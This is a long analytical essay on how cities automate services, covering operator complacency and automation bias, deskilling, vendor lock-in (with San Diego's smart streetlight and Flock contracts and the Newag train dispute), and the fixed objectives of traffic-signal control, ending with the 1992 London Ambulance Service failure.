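An official assigned to monitor an automated system may also stop paying attention. In their research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency, meaning poor monitoring of automation, appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it.

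In a well-known experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers did two cockpit tasks by hand while software monitored the engine gauges. They caught about 82% of the software's failures when its reliability kept rising and falling, but only about 33% when its reliability stayed constant. Volunteers who only had to monitor the gauges missed very little. The steady performance any city would want from its software made people worse at noticing its failures while doing other tasks.

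This is bad news for an engineer who oversees 300 self-adjusting junctions and probably also answers complaints and plans roadworks. The comparison isn't exact, because the volunteers had only seconds to catch a gauge failure, while a junction may stay badly timed for weeks, giving the engineer many more chances to notice. Even so, a driver may well notice the problem first and phone to complain.

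### Following the software's advice

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, where they follow a wrong recommendation from the software, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the software didn't report a problem. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both kinds of error affect experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions can't prevent them.

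Most of the evidence that people defer to machines comes from cockpits and laboratories, and public officials seem to behave differently. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received a prediction of teachers' performance that other evidence contradicted. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert in the first experiment (605 participants), the second (904) or the third (1,345 civil servants), which suggests that they don't defer to advice just because it comes from a machine.

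In the second experiment, participants followed the advice more readily when it predicted poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It was about equally strong whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Civil servants in the third experiment did not show it. That experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suspect that the publicity had made officials more careful. If so, the effect may return as memory of the scandal fades.

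Dutch police officers behaved similarly in *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. An officer who checks recommendations this way will catch errors that are surprising but miss errors that fit what the officer already believes. If Haidian's city brain wrongly predicts a burglary on a street that the police already distrust, an officer is unlikely to question it.

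These results are compatible with the cockpit research because the Dutch participants had a single case and the contradictory evidence in front of them, whereas the pilots and volunteers had to look for the contradiction while doing something else. An official with time and a second source of information can often resist bad advice, as county workers in the United States did when they overrode faulty risk scores. Someone approving the eightieth recommendation of the afternoon is in a situation more like the volunteers'.

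### Losing the skill itself

The study that did most to revive worries about deskilling is about doctors who perform colonoscopies. They pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and detection software highlights suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced.

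Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to the medical publisher HMP Global Learning Network. The odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the whole fall was due to doctors missing adenomas, about one patient in seventeen left with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

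It is far from certain that AI caused the fall, because the study was observational. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, up from 795 in the first, and hurried doctors miss more. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided in the first period. A heavier workload, healthier patients, or a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for would explain this.

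It is also hard to see how experienced doctors could have lost a practised skill in three months, when they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period. A change in attention seems more likely to me than a loss of ability. A doctor who is used to a highlighted screen may search less thoroughly when nothing is highlighted. We can't tell from this study, though, whether attention or ability changed.

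Other research on the same technology suggests the opposite. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from long-term use of detection software. Together, the two studies leave open whether such software makes doctors worse at working alone.

There is even less evidence for city services. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether dispatchers, traffic engineers or water operators perform worse without their software after years of using it. Cyber-security agencies from several countries warned in joint guidance in December 2025 that operators may lose skills, but they did not measure whether this happens. A city could collect the evidence itself by timing its staff in a drill before it installs a system and every year afterwards.

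### How discretion moves to the designers

Front-line staff can lose authority as well as skill. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described how computers were changing who in the Dutch government held discretion, the freedom to decide how a general rule applies to a particular case. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet people and judge their cases. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but software sets the questions and narrows the possible answers. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides routine cases by itself, and the remaining staff design the software, manage the process, or answer the public's questions. Bovens and Zouridis took their main examples from student grants and traffic fines.

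Parking enforcement shows the same change within a city. Suppose vans may stop on a street for five minutes to unload. A warden sees a driver struggling with a piano and walks on. The city then replaces its wardens with camera cars that photograph number plates, and software that fines any van still there after five minutes. If 60 vans a day stay longer than five minutes but leave within eight, whoever set the software's limit at five minutes instead of eight fines those 60 drivers, and may never see any of them. A helpline clerk can explain the fine but doesn't know whether the driver was unloading something heavy.

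The person who typed "5" need not be a programmer. Lin and Wang found through interviews that programmers in Hangzhou could do little until a department had decided which problem it wanted to solve. Discretion had moved, at least partly, to the officials who write the specification. This is better than leaving it to a contractor, because a council can question its own officials, but those officials are still far removed from what happens on the street.

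Moving discretion to the designers also has advantages. Software treats a warden's relatives like anyone else, and a resident can challenge a written threshold more easily than a warden's personal judgement. The Dutch experiments on selective adherence show that human judgement of individual cases can be prejudiced. But a badly chosen threshold affects everyone, not just one warden's district, until somebody changes it, and by then the city may have no wardens left who could take the work back.

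### Which skills a city can afford to lose

Many skills should be allowed to disappear, because keeping all of them alive would take staff time away from more useful work. Nobody trains lift attendants any more, and few people think we are worse off for it. Bainbridge's paper suggests how to tell which skills can go. If shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the machine can do it automatically and nobody has to take over. A lift can stop and wait for a mechanic, but ambulance dispatch has to keep running, so somebody must be able to do it by hand.

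People may still need a skill to judge the software even if they will never have to replace it. An engineer who has forgotten how to time a junction can restore the old timetable but can't easily tell whether the vendor's new version is any good.

Automation can also free people for harder work. Bainbridge cites a simulator study in which pilots with an autopilot planned further ahead during an aircraft emergency, apparently because they no longer had to fly the plane as well. The same pilots planned less when the difficulty came from outside conditions that the autopilot was handling. In another study she cites, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. So automation helps most when staff are overloaded, as they are in many dispatch centres on a Saturday night.

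Cities tend to rely on the same person to monitor an automated system and to do the harder work that automation frees time for. Complacency appears when monitoring competes with other tasks, so a city shouldn't expect its engineer to watch the signals closely while redesigning a dangerous crossing.

Bainbridge agreed with the last reply to her argument, that training and rotation can keep people competent. She suggested having operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Half an hour a shift would give the hypothetical dispatcher about 500 assignments a year instead of nine. Periodically handing control back to operators also helps them stay attentive. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates how people monitor machines, treats this as an established way to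 prevent complacency.

Training does less to reduce automation bias, if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions can't prevent it. Transparency, meaning displays that let operators see what the software is doing, may help more. According to a talk published by NASA, higher degrees of automation bring greater benefits when they work and greater problems when they fail, and transparency can reduce the problems without giving up the benefits. That may well be true for an operator trying to follow a process, but transparency did little for the Dutch police officers, who trusted a recommendation equally with or without an explanation.

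If the software does choose ambulances better, rotation also puts a patient at some risk each time a dispatcher makes an assignment for practice. In a safer exercise, the dispatcher chooses an ambulance before seeing the software's choice, which then goes ahead anyway. This adds no risk for the patient, makes the dispatcher keep track of where the ambulances are, and gives someone a reason to investigate when the two choices differ. But the dispatcher never finds out how their own choice would have turned out, and Bainbridge thought that people learn this kind of work mainly from seeing the results.

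## What lock-in is and what holds a city to a system

A city whose dispatchers practise working by hand can get through a night without its software. It may still be stuck with that software for years, because switching vendors takes far more money and effort than getting through an outage.

### The arithmetic of lock-in

When a rival system works equally well and only money matters, a city is locked in to its present system if

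0 < T × (p − c) < S

where p is the present vendor's price per year, c is the rival's price per year, T is the number of years for which the city will still need the service, and S is the switching cost. If the middle term is below zero, the present vendor is the better choice anyway. If it is above S, the city should leave.

Suppose a city rents its traffic-signal software. A rival offers equally good software for 0.8 million a year, switching would cost 1.5 million, and the city expects to need such software for five more years.

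| Present vendor's price per year | Saving over five years from the rival's price | What the city should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 million | −0.25 million | Stay, because it would choose this vendor again |
| 1.0 million | 1.0 million | Stay, but only because it is locked in |
| 1.1 million | 1.5 million | Either, because leaving breaks even |
| 1.2 million | 2.0 million | Leave |

The current vendor can therefore charge up to 1.1 million a year, nearly 38% more than its rival, before switching would save the city money. This limit depends on how far ahead the city looks. If the city expected to need the service for ten years, the vendor could charge only 0.95 million. A mayor who counts only the savings made before an election two years away would accept up to 1.55 million.

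The switching cost should include everything the city would lose by switching systems, including staff time and delays to drivers during the changeover. It should not include what the city spent on the old system, because that money is gone whether or not the city switches. Officials may find this hard to accept, especially if they approved the spending.

Leaving may also have benefits other than saving money. If the rival's software would prevent injuries at crossings, the city has to add the value of preventing them to the money saved. Otherwise it could keep a dangerous system because it undercounted the benefit of leaving.

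### Cheap at first, expensive later

Vendors compete for a city's business before it signs because they know a locked-in customer is valuable. Farrell and Klemperer's survey of the economics of this competition, *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006), describes "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing, in which a vendor sets a low price to attract customers and a high one once leaving has become expensive.

This need not cost the customer more overall. Suppose it costs any vendor 0.8 million a year to run the signal software. To win the city's contract, one vendor charges 0.5 million a year for the first five years, then 1.1 million a year for the next five. The city pays 8 million over the ten years, the same as it would have paid at cost. The overcharge of 0.3 million in each later year offsets an equal discount in each earlier year, so the later prices alone don't show whether the city overpaid.

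Farrell and Klemperer accept that the simplest models work like this, but think that real markets usually work less well. Vendors competing for a sale often offer discounts smaller than the profit they make later, and on balance Farrell and Klemperer expect switching costs to raise prices. The changing price also distorts the city's choices. While the software is cheap, the city may install it at junctions that hardly need it. In year six, if the vendor charges slightly too much, the city may spend 1.5 million on moving to a rival whose system costs just as much to run. The mayor who benefits from the early discount has often left office before the overcharge begins.

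The early discount also depends on having rivals at the start, so a city that signs without inviting other bids may pay the high price later without ever having had the low one. Google's Green Light is an exception for a different reason. It has been free so far, and a city that leaves keeps its new signal timings, so Google would have little power to charge a high price later.

### When other cities' choices matter

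The switching cost in the example comes from the city's own past purchases. Other cities' purchases matter too if a system becomes more valuable as more cities adopt it, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. The classic model is by W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. With invented numbers, it works as follows:

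1. Two traffic platforms, A and B, compete for cities. A coastal city values A at 10 and B at 8, while an inland city values A at 8 and B at 10.
2. Each city that adopts a platform adds 0.5 to its value for every later city, because more engineers know it and more devices work with it.
3. Cities choose one at a time, and the next to choose is equally likely to be coastal or inland.
4. At first, each city picks its natural favourite. But once A is five cities ahead, its lead is worth 2.5 to an inland city, which outweighs that city's natural preference of 2 for B.
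5. From then on, every city picks A, and B never catches up.

Each platform has an even chance of winning, and on average it takes 25 choices before one has the decisive lead. The winner is the platform whose natural customers happened to buy early. With other numbers, the platform that would have served everyone better in the long run can lose.

Arthur's main model assumes that nobody owns either of the competing technologies, so nobody can cut the price of the one that falls behind. City platforms do have owners, and Farrell and Klemperer point out that owners compete for early customers with low prices, which can cancel or even reverse the advantage of an early lead. The model therefore probably overstates the role of luck in sales of city software.

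Flock Safety, an American company, sells automated licence plate readers, a product with increasing returns. The cameras feed a central database, so police in one state can search for a car recorded in another, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*. Each new customer makes the network more useful to the others, at least where the law lets them share data.

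Some customers have left even this network. KPBS reports that Reno cancelled its contract with Flock and immediately switched to a rival, Axon. The Los Angeles police declined to renew their Flock contracts in July 2026, citing privacy concerns, and are now poised to install hundreds of Axon's readers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Ana suspends its Flock license plate reader camera system* (2026). The network's size had itself become a reason to leave. Lilly Irani, a professor who campaigned against the cameras in San Diego, said that people grew concerned when they realised they were looking at "a national data-sharing network". She is quoted in *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by PANA, an immigrant-rights group that also opposed the cameras.

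### Is lock-in anyone's fault?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that people complain about lock-in too readily. Their 1995 paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* makes roughly this argument:

1. Switching costs are real costs. If moving would cost the city 1.5 million and save it 1 million, staying is the right decision, even though the city would choose differently if it were starting again.
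2. A choice that people regret later may still have been the best one they could make with what they knew at the time.
3. So lock-in is a fault only if a better path was foreseeable and feasible, and people failed to take it.
4. Such cases are probably rare, because anyone who can see the better path can usually profit by offering it.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose the present vendor charges 1 million a year and the city would lose half a million by switching. If a rival charges 0.8 million a year and can run the software for 0.5 million, it would earn 1.5 million over five years. It could then offer the city 0.6 million towards the cost of moving and still make a profit of 0.9 million.

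A smart city vendor has not necessarily done anything wrong just because its customers can't afford to leave, although critics often charge that it has. It may have offered the best system at the best price, and any system that takes months to install will take some effort to replace. To support that charge, a critic has to show that the city could have had a better deal when it signed, and that its officials could have known this.

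But Liebowitz and Margolis's first step takes the switching cost as given, and vendors can influence it. Suppose moving would naturally cost the city 0.5 million, and the vendor raises this to 1.5 million by making the city's data hard to export. The vendor can then charge up to 1.1 million a year before the city leaves, instead of 0.9 million, which is an extra 1 million over five years. Once the barrier exists, staying may well be the city's best choice, but the city is paying more because of a barrier that has produced nothing of value.

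Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably make their products incompatible too often, because even inefficient incompatibility can be profitable. Vendors can sometimes rightly reply that incompatibility is a by-product of good engineering, since parts designed to work together often work better. A city therefore has to look at where each part of its switching cost comes from.

### Five sources of switching cost

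A city that wanted to replace its signal software could face costs from five directions:

| Source | What the city would face |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The rival's software can't control the boxes at the roadside, so the city has to replace them |
| Data and formats | Only the present vendor's software can read ten years of traffic counts |
| Contract terms | The city owes an exit fee or has paid for a year in advance |
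| Staff routines | Engineers have to learn new screens and rewrite their procedures |
| Constituencies | The police use the junction cameras and lobby to keep them |

The last row is easy to misuse. If the police would lose useful footage, that is a loss of service, which the city should count when it compares the two systems. A constituency adds to the switching cost only when its opposition causes further harm, such as a year's delay or a lost vote in the council. It also has little reason to object to a rival that supplies the same footage, so constituencies tend to tie a city to a kind of technology more than to a particular vendor.

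### San Diego's first smart streetlights

In 2016, San Diego made a $30 million deal with a subsidiary of General Electric to put sensors in its streetlights. Officials told the council that the new lamps would save energy, and that the sensors would measure air quality and count cars, bicycles and pedestrians. The energy savings were supposed to pay for the programme.

Goodman and Paul (2020) write in *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance* that a close look at the contract would have revealed that the lights were likely to carry video cameras. The vendor would also own all the "processed data" derived from the project, although city agencies would have access to the underlying data.

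Goodman and Paul report about 4,000 lights in San Diego's network, Wray (2023) reports 3,200 in *Three years after deactivation, smart streetlights are back in San Diego*, and PANA reports 3,000. The highest figure comes from the original deal and the others count the lights installed, so the city may have installed fewer than it planned.

The city had bought the system for its planners, and the police took well over a year to realise that the streetlights contained cameras. They began using the footage in 2018 to investigate crimes, including a fatal shooting. In May 2020, Ubicquia, a Florida electronics company, bought the technology. The city's contract ran out in June, and officials asked Ubicquia to shut everything down until the council approved a new contract. Ubicquia turned off the traffic and environmental data but offered to keep the video available to the police for free. Mayor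 Kevin Faulconer accepted, according to Voice of San Diego, so only the police could still use the system.

Free video also kept the police interested while Ubicquia was negotiating a new contract. Its chief executive, Ian Aaron, told officials that the streetlights had helped solve more than 380 violent crimes in two years. But Voice of San Diego reported that investigators had used the cameras at least 392 times, sometimes for vandalism or illegal dumping, and had marked the video as unhelpful in 29% of cases. Aaron seems to have counted nearly every use as a solved violent crime.

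The council blocked funding that summer, and in September the mayor ordered his staff to cut off access to the network. The staff couldn't cut power to the cameras without also turning off the streetlights, because the two shared a supply. Voice of San Diego reported that "hundreds" of streetlights would have gone dark. If every camera in the network shared its lamp's supply, the number would have been in the thousands.

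Staff instead had AT&T cut the network connection so that no footage could leave the devices. Ubicquia then removed the city's login credentials and cut the software service to the devices. The cameras still had power, so they kept recording and deleted the footage after five days. Aaron said his company could write a software switch, but the units "were not designed for this originally". When the city asked Ubicquia to reduce the five days to zero, he replied that he would be happy to help once the city had paid for the previous year. That bill was listed as $771,480 in the proposed new contract.

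Four of the five sources of switching cost were present in this case. The shared power supply was a hardware problem, only Ubicquia could decrypt the footage, the city had an unpaid bill and no contract, and the police wanted to keep the cameras. The fifth source, staff routines, mattered less. According to an internal memo, the programme had lacked properly trained staff, so few people had routines to change.

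None of this kept San Diego using the system, so the city was not locked in. Its police lost access within weeks of the mayor's order. But the city could not fully turn off cameras on its own lampposts, which is a serious loss of control even for a city that has stopped using the system.

On this point, the 2016 deal meets even Liebowitz and Margolis's strict test. A separate switch for the cameras was feasible, since electricians have known how to wire two devices separately for over a century. Officials could also have foreseen that a city might want to turn off a camera and leave the light on. If they had read the contract closely, they could have asked for the switch before they signed.

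### Did San Diego come back because it was locked in?

In November 2023, the council approved a five-year contract with Ubicquia for 500 new streetlight cameras, with Flock supplying the plate readers as a subcontractor. The city was returning to a vendor it had left amid a privacy scandal and a dispute over money.

This looks like lock-in, and the way San Diego bought the system adds to the suspicion. The contract was exempt from competitive bidding because the city's purchasing agent had certified that the system needed to come from a single source. Two years later, the council's president and his deputy wanted the police to look at other suppliers of plate readers, and wrote in *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia* (LaCava and Lee, 2025) that reviewing all qualified vendors was in the city's best interest.

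By 2023, the inequality was reversed for San Diego, which had very little to lose by choosing another vendor. Its old contract had ended three years earlier, and the police had no live system that a switch would disrupt. Wray reports that the city couldn't reactivate the old sensors because maintenance on them had stopped. It therefore needed new hardware whichever vendor it chose. Ubicquia agreed to remove the old sensors wherever it installed new ones, but a rival could presumably have done the same. With a switching cost near zero, San Diego could have chosen a rival if it preferred one.

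It is less clear that the city really preferred Ubicquia. The best evidence is a police memo, *The San Diego Police Department's Response to the Privacy Advisory Board's Questions* (Lara, 2023). It states that the police had extensively reviewed other vendors' capabilities and prices and considered buying the cameras and plate readers separately. They favoured Ubicquia because it could combine both on one platform. The city also claimed that this cost less than two separate systems.

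That evidence comes from the buyer. Lara was writing for the department that wanted the cameras, and the contract later named him as its administrator. He names no other vendor and gives no prices. Without competing bids, nobody can tell whether a rival would have offered San Diego something better. The city probably returned because it wanted cameras again, and chose the vendor without testing the alternatives.

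The first system still helped to bring about the second. The city's Sustainability Department, not the police, proposed the streetlights in 2016. By 2023, the police had used the video in about 400 cases and, by their own account, found it critical or meaningfully helpful in roughly half. They came to want cameras because the city had installed some for another purpose. This is path dependence, in which early events shape later choices, but here it works by changing what people want and doesn't require a switching cost. A city should therefore be careful about accepting a free trial, even one it can leave at any time.

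### Leaving for the second time

Critics of San Diego's 2023 contract asked why a city spending nearly $12 million would not own the cameras or be allowed to move them, according to La Jolla Light's *San Diego poised to spend nearly $12 million on police smart streetlight* (2023). Their worry was reasonable, because under the contract Ubicquia owned the units and charged $450 to move one, and the city's access to the data would end with the contract.

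But renting also made the system easier to leave. San Diego could end the contract on 30 days' notice, or at any time if the council withdrew its annual approval. Ubicquia would then have to remove every unit within 90 days at no extra cost, and the city would keep the new lamps. The city would lose the rest of that year's fee, at most about $2 million. If San Diego had owned the cameras, it would have had to remove them itself and might have been left with 500 units that no other vendor could use.

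The contract also limited how much Ubicquia could raise its price once the city was locked in. It set the fee at $4,025 per unit per year and capped annual increases at local inflation or 5%, whichever was lower. Ubicquia would have had to wait until renewal to ask for much more.

San Diego used this exit in November 2026. The police interest had protected the system for some time. In December 2025, the council renewed its approval of the streetlight cameras by 6 votes to 2 and of the plate readers by 5 to 3, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). Police put the cost of installing, activating and relocating the units at $3,519,300. The city had already spent that money, so it was not a reason to keep the system.

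Then news broke that police had used the plate readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. On 16 November 2026, the council voted to withdraw its approval of the readers unanimously and of the cameras by 5 to 2, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). The police denied any misuse and said the system had helped solve 941 cases since 2023.

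By noon the next day, every officer had lost access except two administrators who were winding the system down. Four days after the vote, Flock confirmed that it had disconnected its services. PANA reports that, according to a police spokesperson, Ubicquia would remove the cameras at no cost. The cameras stay on their poles until the parties agree on the removal. In 2020, Ubicquia had made its help conditional on payment.

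San Diego's council could not drop the license plate readers and keep the streetlight cameras because the contract did not allow the city to unbundle them, according to Balc (2026), in *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*. Two members voted to keep the cameras and lost. A bundle like this makes it harder for a city to leave a system when it objects to only one part, even if the contract has no exit fee.

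San Diego's vote withdrew permission for the technology itself, whereas Los Angeles and Reno turned from Flock to Axon. San Diego's police may miss the readers, but no other company can replace Flock there unless the council changes its mind.

San Diego could leave within a week partly because the streetlights stayed on and traffic kept moving, although detectives lost a source of evidence. A city that ended its contract for traffic signals or ambulance dispatch would first need a replacement running, and the current vendor could use that as leverage.

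### Trains that would not start

A vendor can also raise the cost of leaving by making its equipment hard for anyone else to repair. A dispute in Poland is about whether a train manufacturer did this secretly.

Lower Silesian Railways, which runs regional trains around Wrocław, hired an independent workshop, SPS, to overhaul trains built by the Polish manufacturer Newag. After the overhaul, some trains would not start. SPS could find no mechanical fault, so it hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, to examine the software.

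In December 2023, the researchers reported finding code that locked a train under certain conditions. Some versions locked the train after it had stood still for a number of days, and some contained the map coordinates of workshops that competed with Newag. A train in for a long repair would therefore stop working, and its owner would naturally blame the workshop. The researchers reported finding locks in several operators' trains, which makes it harder to blame one workshop for them.

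Newag denied putting any such locks in its software and suggested that someone else had tampered with the trains. It sued the researchers and SPS for copyright infringement and unfair competition. When the researchers described the litigation at a conference in Hamburg in December 2024, no court had decided who wrote the code.

If the researchers are right, the locks were a switching cost that Newag, the manufacturer, created and hid. Under Liebowitz and Margolis's test, the railway would then not be at fault, because it could not have foreseen code that nobody had told it about. This would not excuse Newag, because the test is about whether buyers missed a better path and has little to do with sellers who conceal one. If Newag is right, someone altered the software on several operators' trains without the operators noticing.

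## How a fixed objective limits what a service can do

A city that can't afford to replace a system may still get what it needs by changing what the system does. Suppose a school opens on the side street at the invented junction, and the engineer wants to give children more time to cross. The city hardly needs a new vendor if the engineer can do this by changing one number. Otherwise, it has to keep signals timed for the traffic before the school opened.

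Automated control is rigid if the people responsible for a service can't change the control system's objective or limits when circumstances call for it. Inaccurate control is a different problem, which better data can fix. For example, if a faulty sensor at a traffic signal misses half the cars on a side street, the street gets too little green time until the sensor is replaced. But if the signal's objective counts only vehicles, children may wait too long to cross however well the sensors work. A city can distinguish the two problems by asking whether perfect data would produce the result it wants.

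Some rules are strict on purpose, so that nobody can give two crossing roads a green light at once or skip the amber light to save a few seconds. Strict rules also limit what an intruder can do. *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you* (Mirjalili, 2026) describes an American study of a network of 100 traffic lights, in which researchers showed that an attacker could freeze the lights or change their timing. A strict rule becomes rigid control only if circumstances change and the people responsible cannot change the rule. The 20-second minimum green for the side street suits most pedestrians, but if a care home opens nearby, its residents may need 26 seconds to cross.

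### Three levels of change

People can change what an automated system does at three levels:

| Level | At the junction | In ambulance dispatch | Who can usually make the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single action | Give pedestrians a green light now | Send a different ambulance | The police officer or dispatcher on duty |
| A limit or parameter | Raise the side street's minimum green from 20 seconds to 26 | Let the software choose only if an ambulance is within 8 minutes, not 11 | An engineer or manager with access to the settings |
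| The objective | Count the time that pedestrians wait as well as drivers | Consider whether a crew knows the area as well as how near it is | The vendor, or the city if it controls the software |

People who can't change the objective or the settings often use cruder workarounds. An officer without access to the settings can give pedestrians a green light by hand, but with a 90-second cycle, the officer has to press a button 40 times an hour. An engineer who can't change the objective can lengthen the minimum green time, but this also holds up traffic at three in the morning, when nobody is crossing.

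The objective is usually the hardest part of a control system to access. SCOOT and SCATS, two of the most widely used adaptive traffic-signal systems, together control more than 60,000 junctions. *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reports that their exact workings are a business secret. A city's own engineers may therefore be unable to read the formula that times their signals, let alone change it.

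### Max-pressure control by hand

Researchers publish the formula for max-pressure control, so anyone can check what it counts. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, trace it to a 1992 method for sending packets of data through radio networks. Varaiya's version for traffic signals, from 2013, has three steps:

1. For each traffic movement, count the vehicles waiting and subtract the average queue on the road ahead.
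2. Multiply the difference by the number of vehicles per second that can leave on green. Add up the results for all the movements that would get a green light together. The total is the pressure of that phase.
3. Give the green light to the phase with the highest pressure, then repeat the calculation a few seconds later.

As a formula, the pressure of a phase is

P = Σ c × (x − Σ r·y)

where x is the number of vehicles waiting to make a movement, y is the number in each queue on the road ahead, r is the share of drivers who will join that queue, and c is the number of vehicles per second that can leave on green. With invented queues at the same junction, the sums look like this:

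| | Main road | Side street |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles waiting | 12 | 7 |
| Queues on the road ahead | 10 (60% of drivers will join) and 5 (40%) | 2 (50%) and 2 (50%) |
| Average queue ahead | 8 | 2 |
| Difference | 4 | 5 |
| Pressure, at 0.5 vehicles per second | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The side street gets the green light even though fewer cars are waiting there, because most drivers on the main road would only join another long queue.

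Max-pressure control is guaranteed to stop queues from growing without limit if any way of running the signals could, and it needs no traffic forecast. The proof assumes that the share of drivers making each turn never changes and that queues take up no space, but on a real street a full road blocks the junction behind it. The guarantee covers average queues, not individual waits, so a driver could still sit at a red light for a very long time.

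The guarantee doesn't cover pedestrians. Al Asif and colleagues note that nothing in a packet network corresponds to pedestrians' needs. Suppose pedestrians cross in their own phase, while all the traffic stops. No vehicle moves in that phase, so its pressure is zero. The side street's pressure is 2.5, so the controller won't choose the pedestrian phase, whether one person is waiting or 200. It can choose that phase only if no vehicle phase has a pressure above zero, which happens when the roads are empty or the roads ahead are jammed. On a busy street that keeps moving, pedestrians never get a green light, even when every sensor is working.

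An engineer can solve this by adding a limit, such as a green light for pedestrians once somebody has waited 80 seconds. The engineer can also change the objective. In *A Max Pressure Algorithm for Traffic Signals Considering Pedestrian Queues*, Liu, Gayah and Levin (2024) add waiting pedestrians to the pressure, multiplied by a weight, λ, between 0 and 1. If 20 people are waiting and five can set off per second, their pressure is 100λ, which exceeds the side street's only if λ is above 0.025. With λ at 0.05, ten people have the same pressure as the side street's seven cars. A lone pedestrian has a pressure of only 0.25 and could still wait a long time, so a limit is still needed to guarantee each person a turn.

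Liu and colleagues say that individual traffic engineers would choose these values according to how they weigh drivers' time against pedestrians' time. That is a political judgement, but a city may never discuss it if engineers make it by entering a number in a settings menu.

In a simulation of 25 junctions, counting pedestrians produced less total delay per person than the waiting limit at every level of traffic tested. Raising λ cut pedestrians' delay considerably and barely affected drivers until λ reached about 0.01, after which drivers' delay rose rapidly.

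Pedestrians waited even less under the original rule, although it didn't count them. In this simulation they didn't need a phase of their own, because they could cross alongside whichever traffic had the green light, and turning cars had to give way to them. An uncounted group can do well if its needs happen to match those of a counted group. But someone who wants to cross the main road late at night has to wait for the side street's green light, and without a car there, the side street has no pressure to trigger it.

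### Signals that count more people

In more recent studies, researchers have tried to build fairness into the objective from the start. They all tested their own controllers in simulation, so the results may be better than a city would get on real streets.

Riehl and colleagues made two changes to the kind of rule that SCOOT and SCATS use. Normally, the busiest approach gets more green time as it fills up. In their version, it gets less if drivers at the red light have already waited a long time. This penalty rises exponentially with waiting time, so one very long wait counts far more than several short ones. Their controller can also end a green light early if few cars are using it. In a model of five junctions in Esslingen, Germany, it significantly reduced excessive waits and the gap between main-road and side-road drivers, with little or no loss of efficiency. But because the real formulas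 are secret, they had to compare it with their own reconstruction of SCOOT and SCATS. The penalty is also based on how long vehicles wait, so it helps the side street's drivers more directly than the children on the pavement.

Other researchers have included pedestrians by letting software learn its own rule through trial and error in a simulator. In *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), pedestrians waited an average of 2.1 seconds under the learned controller, as short as their wait at crossings without signals, compared with 5.9 seconds under fixed-time signals. The learned controller switched the lights more than five times as often as the fixed one.

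*DeCoR* (2026) models a real street where pedestrians outnumber vehicles by eleven to one, so an objective that counted only vehicles would leave out most of the people there. The results depended heavily on the details of the objective. One version shortened the longest wait by 31.8% for vehicles and 17.8% for pedestrians, while another shortened it by 21.6% for vehicles and changed it by only 1.0% for pedestrians.

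An objective that counts vehicles also neglects bus passengers, because it treats a bus with 40 passengers like a car with one. The studies suggest that adding a neglected group to the objective is technically easy, but a city can't do it if its vendor keeps the formula secret.

### The London Ambulance Service in 1992

In October 1992, the London Ambulance Service let software choose ambulances for the whole city, and gave up after a day and a half. According to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), the service was taking between 1,300 and 1,600 emergency calls a day. Before then, staff wrote each call on a paper form, which went by conveyor belt to a collection point and then to an allocator, who picked an ambulance. The new software was designed to propose the nearest available ambulance instead. If that ambulance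 could arrive within 11 minutes, the call taker could send it immediately. An experienced allocator would choose only in the remaining cases.

The design relied on near-perfect information about where every ambulance was and whether it was free. Crews had to report this by pressing buttons in their vehicles in the right order. Some forgot under pressure, some were in places with poor radio reception, and some took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. For a time, an error in a formula also made the software miss every 53rd vehicle in the fleet.

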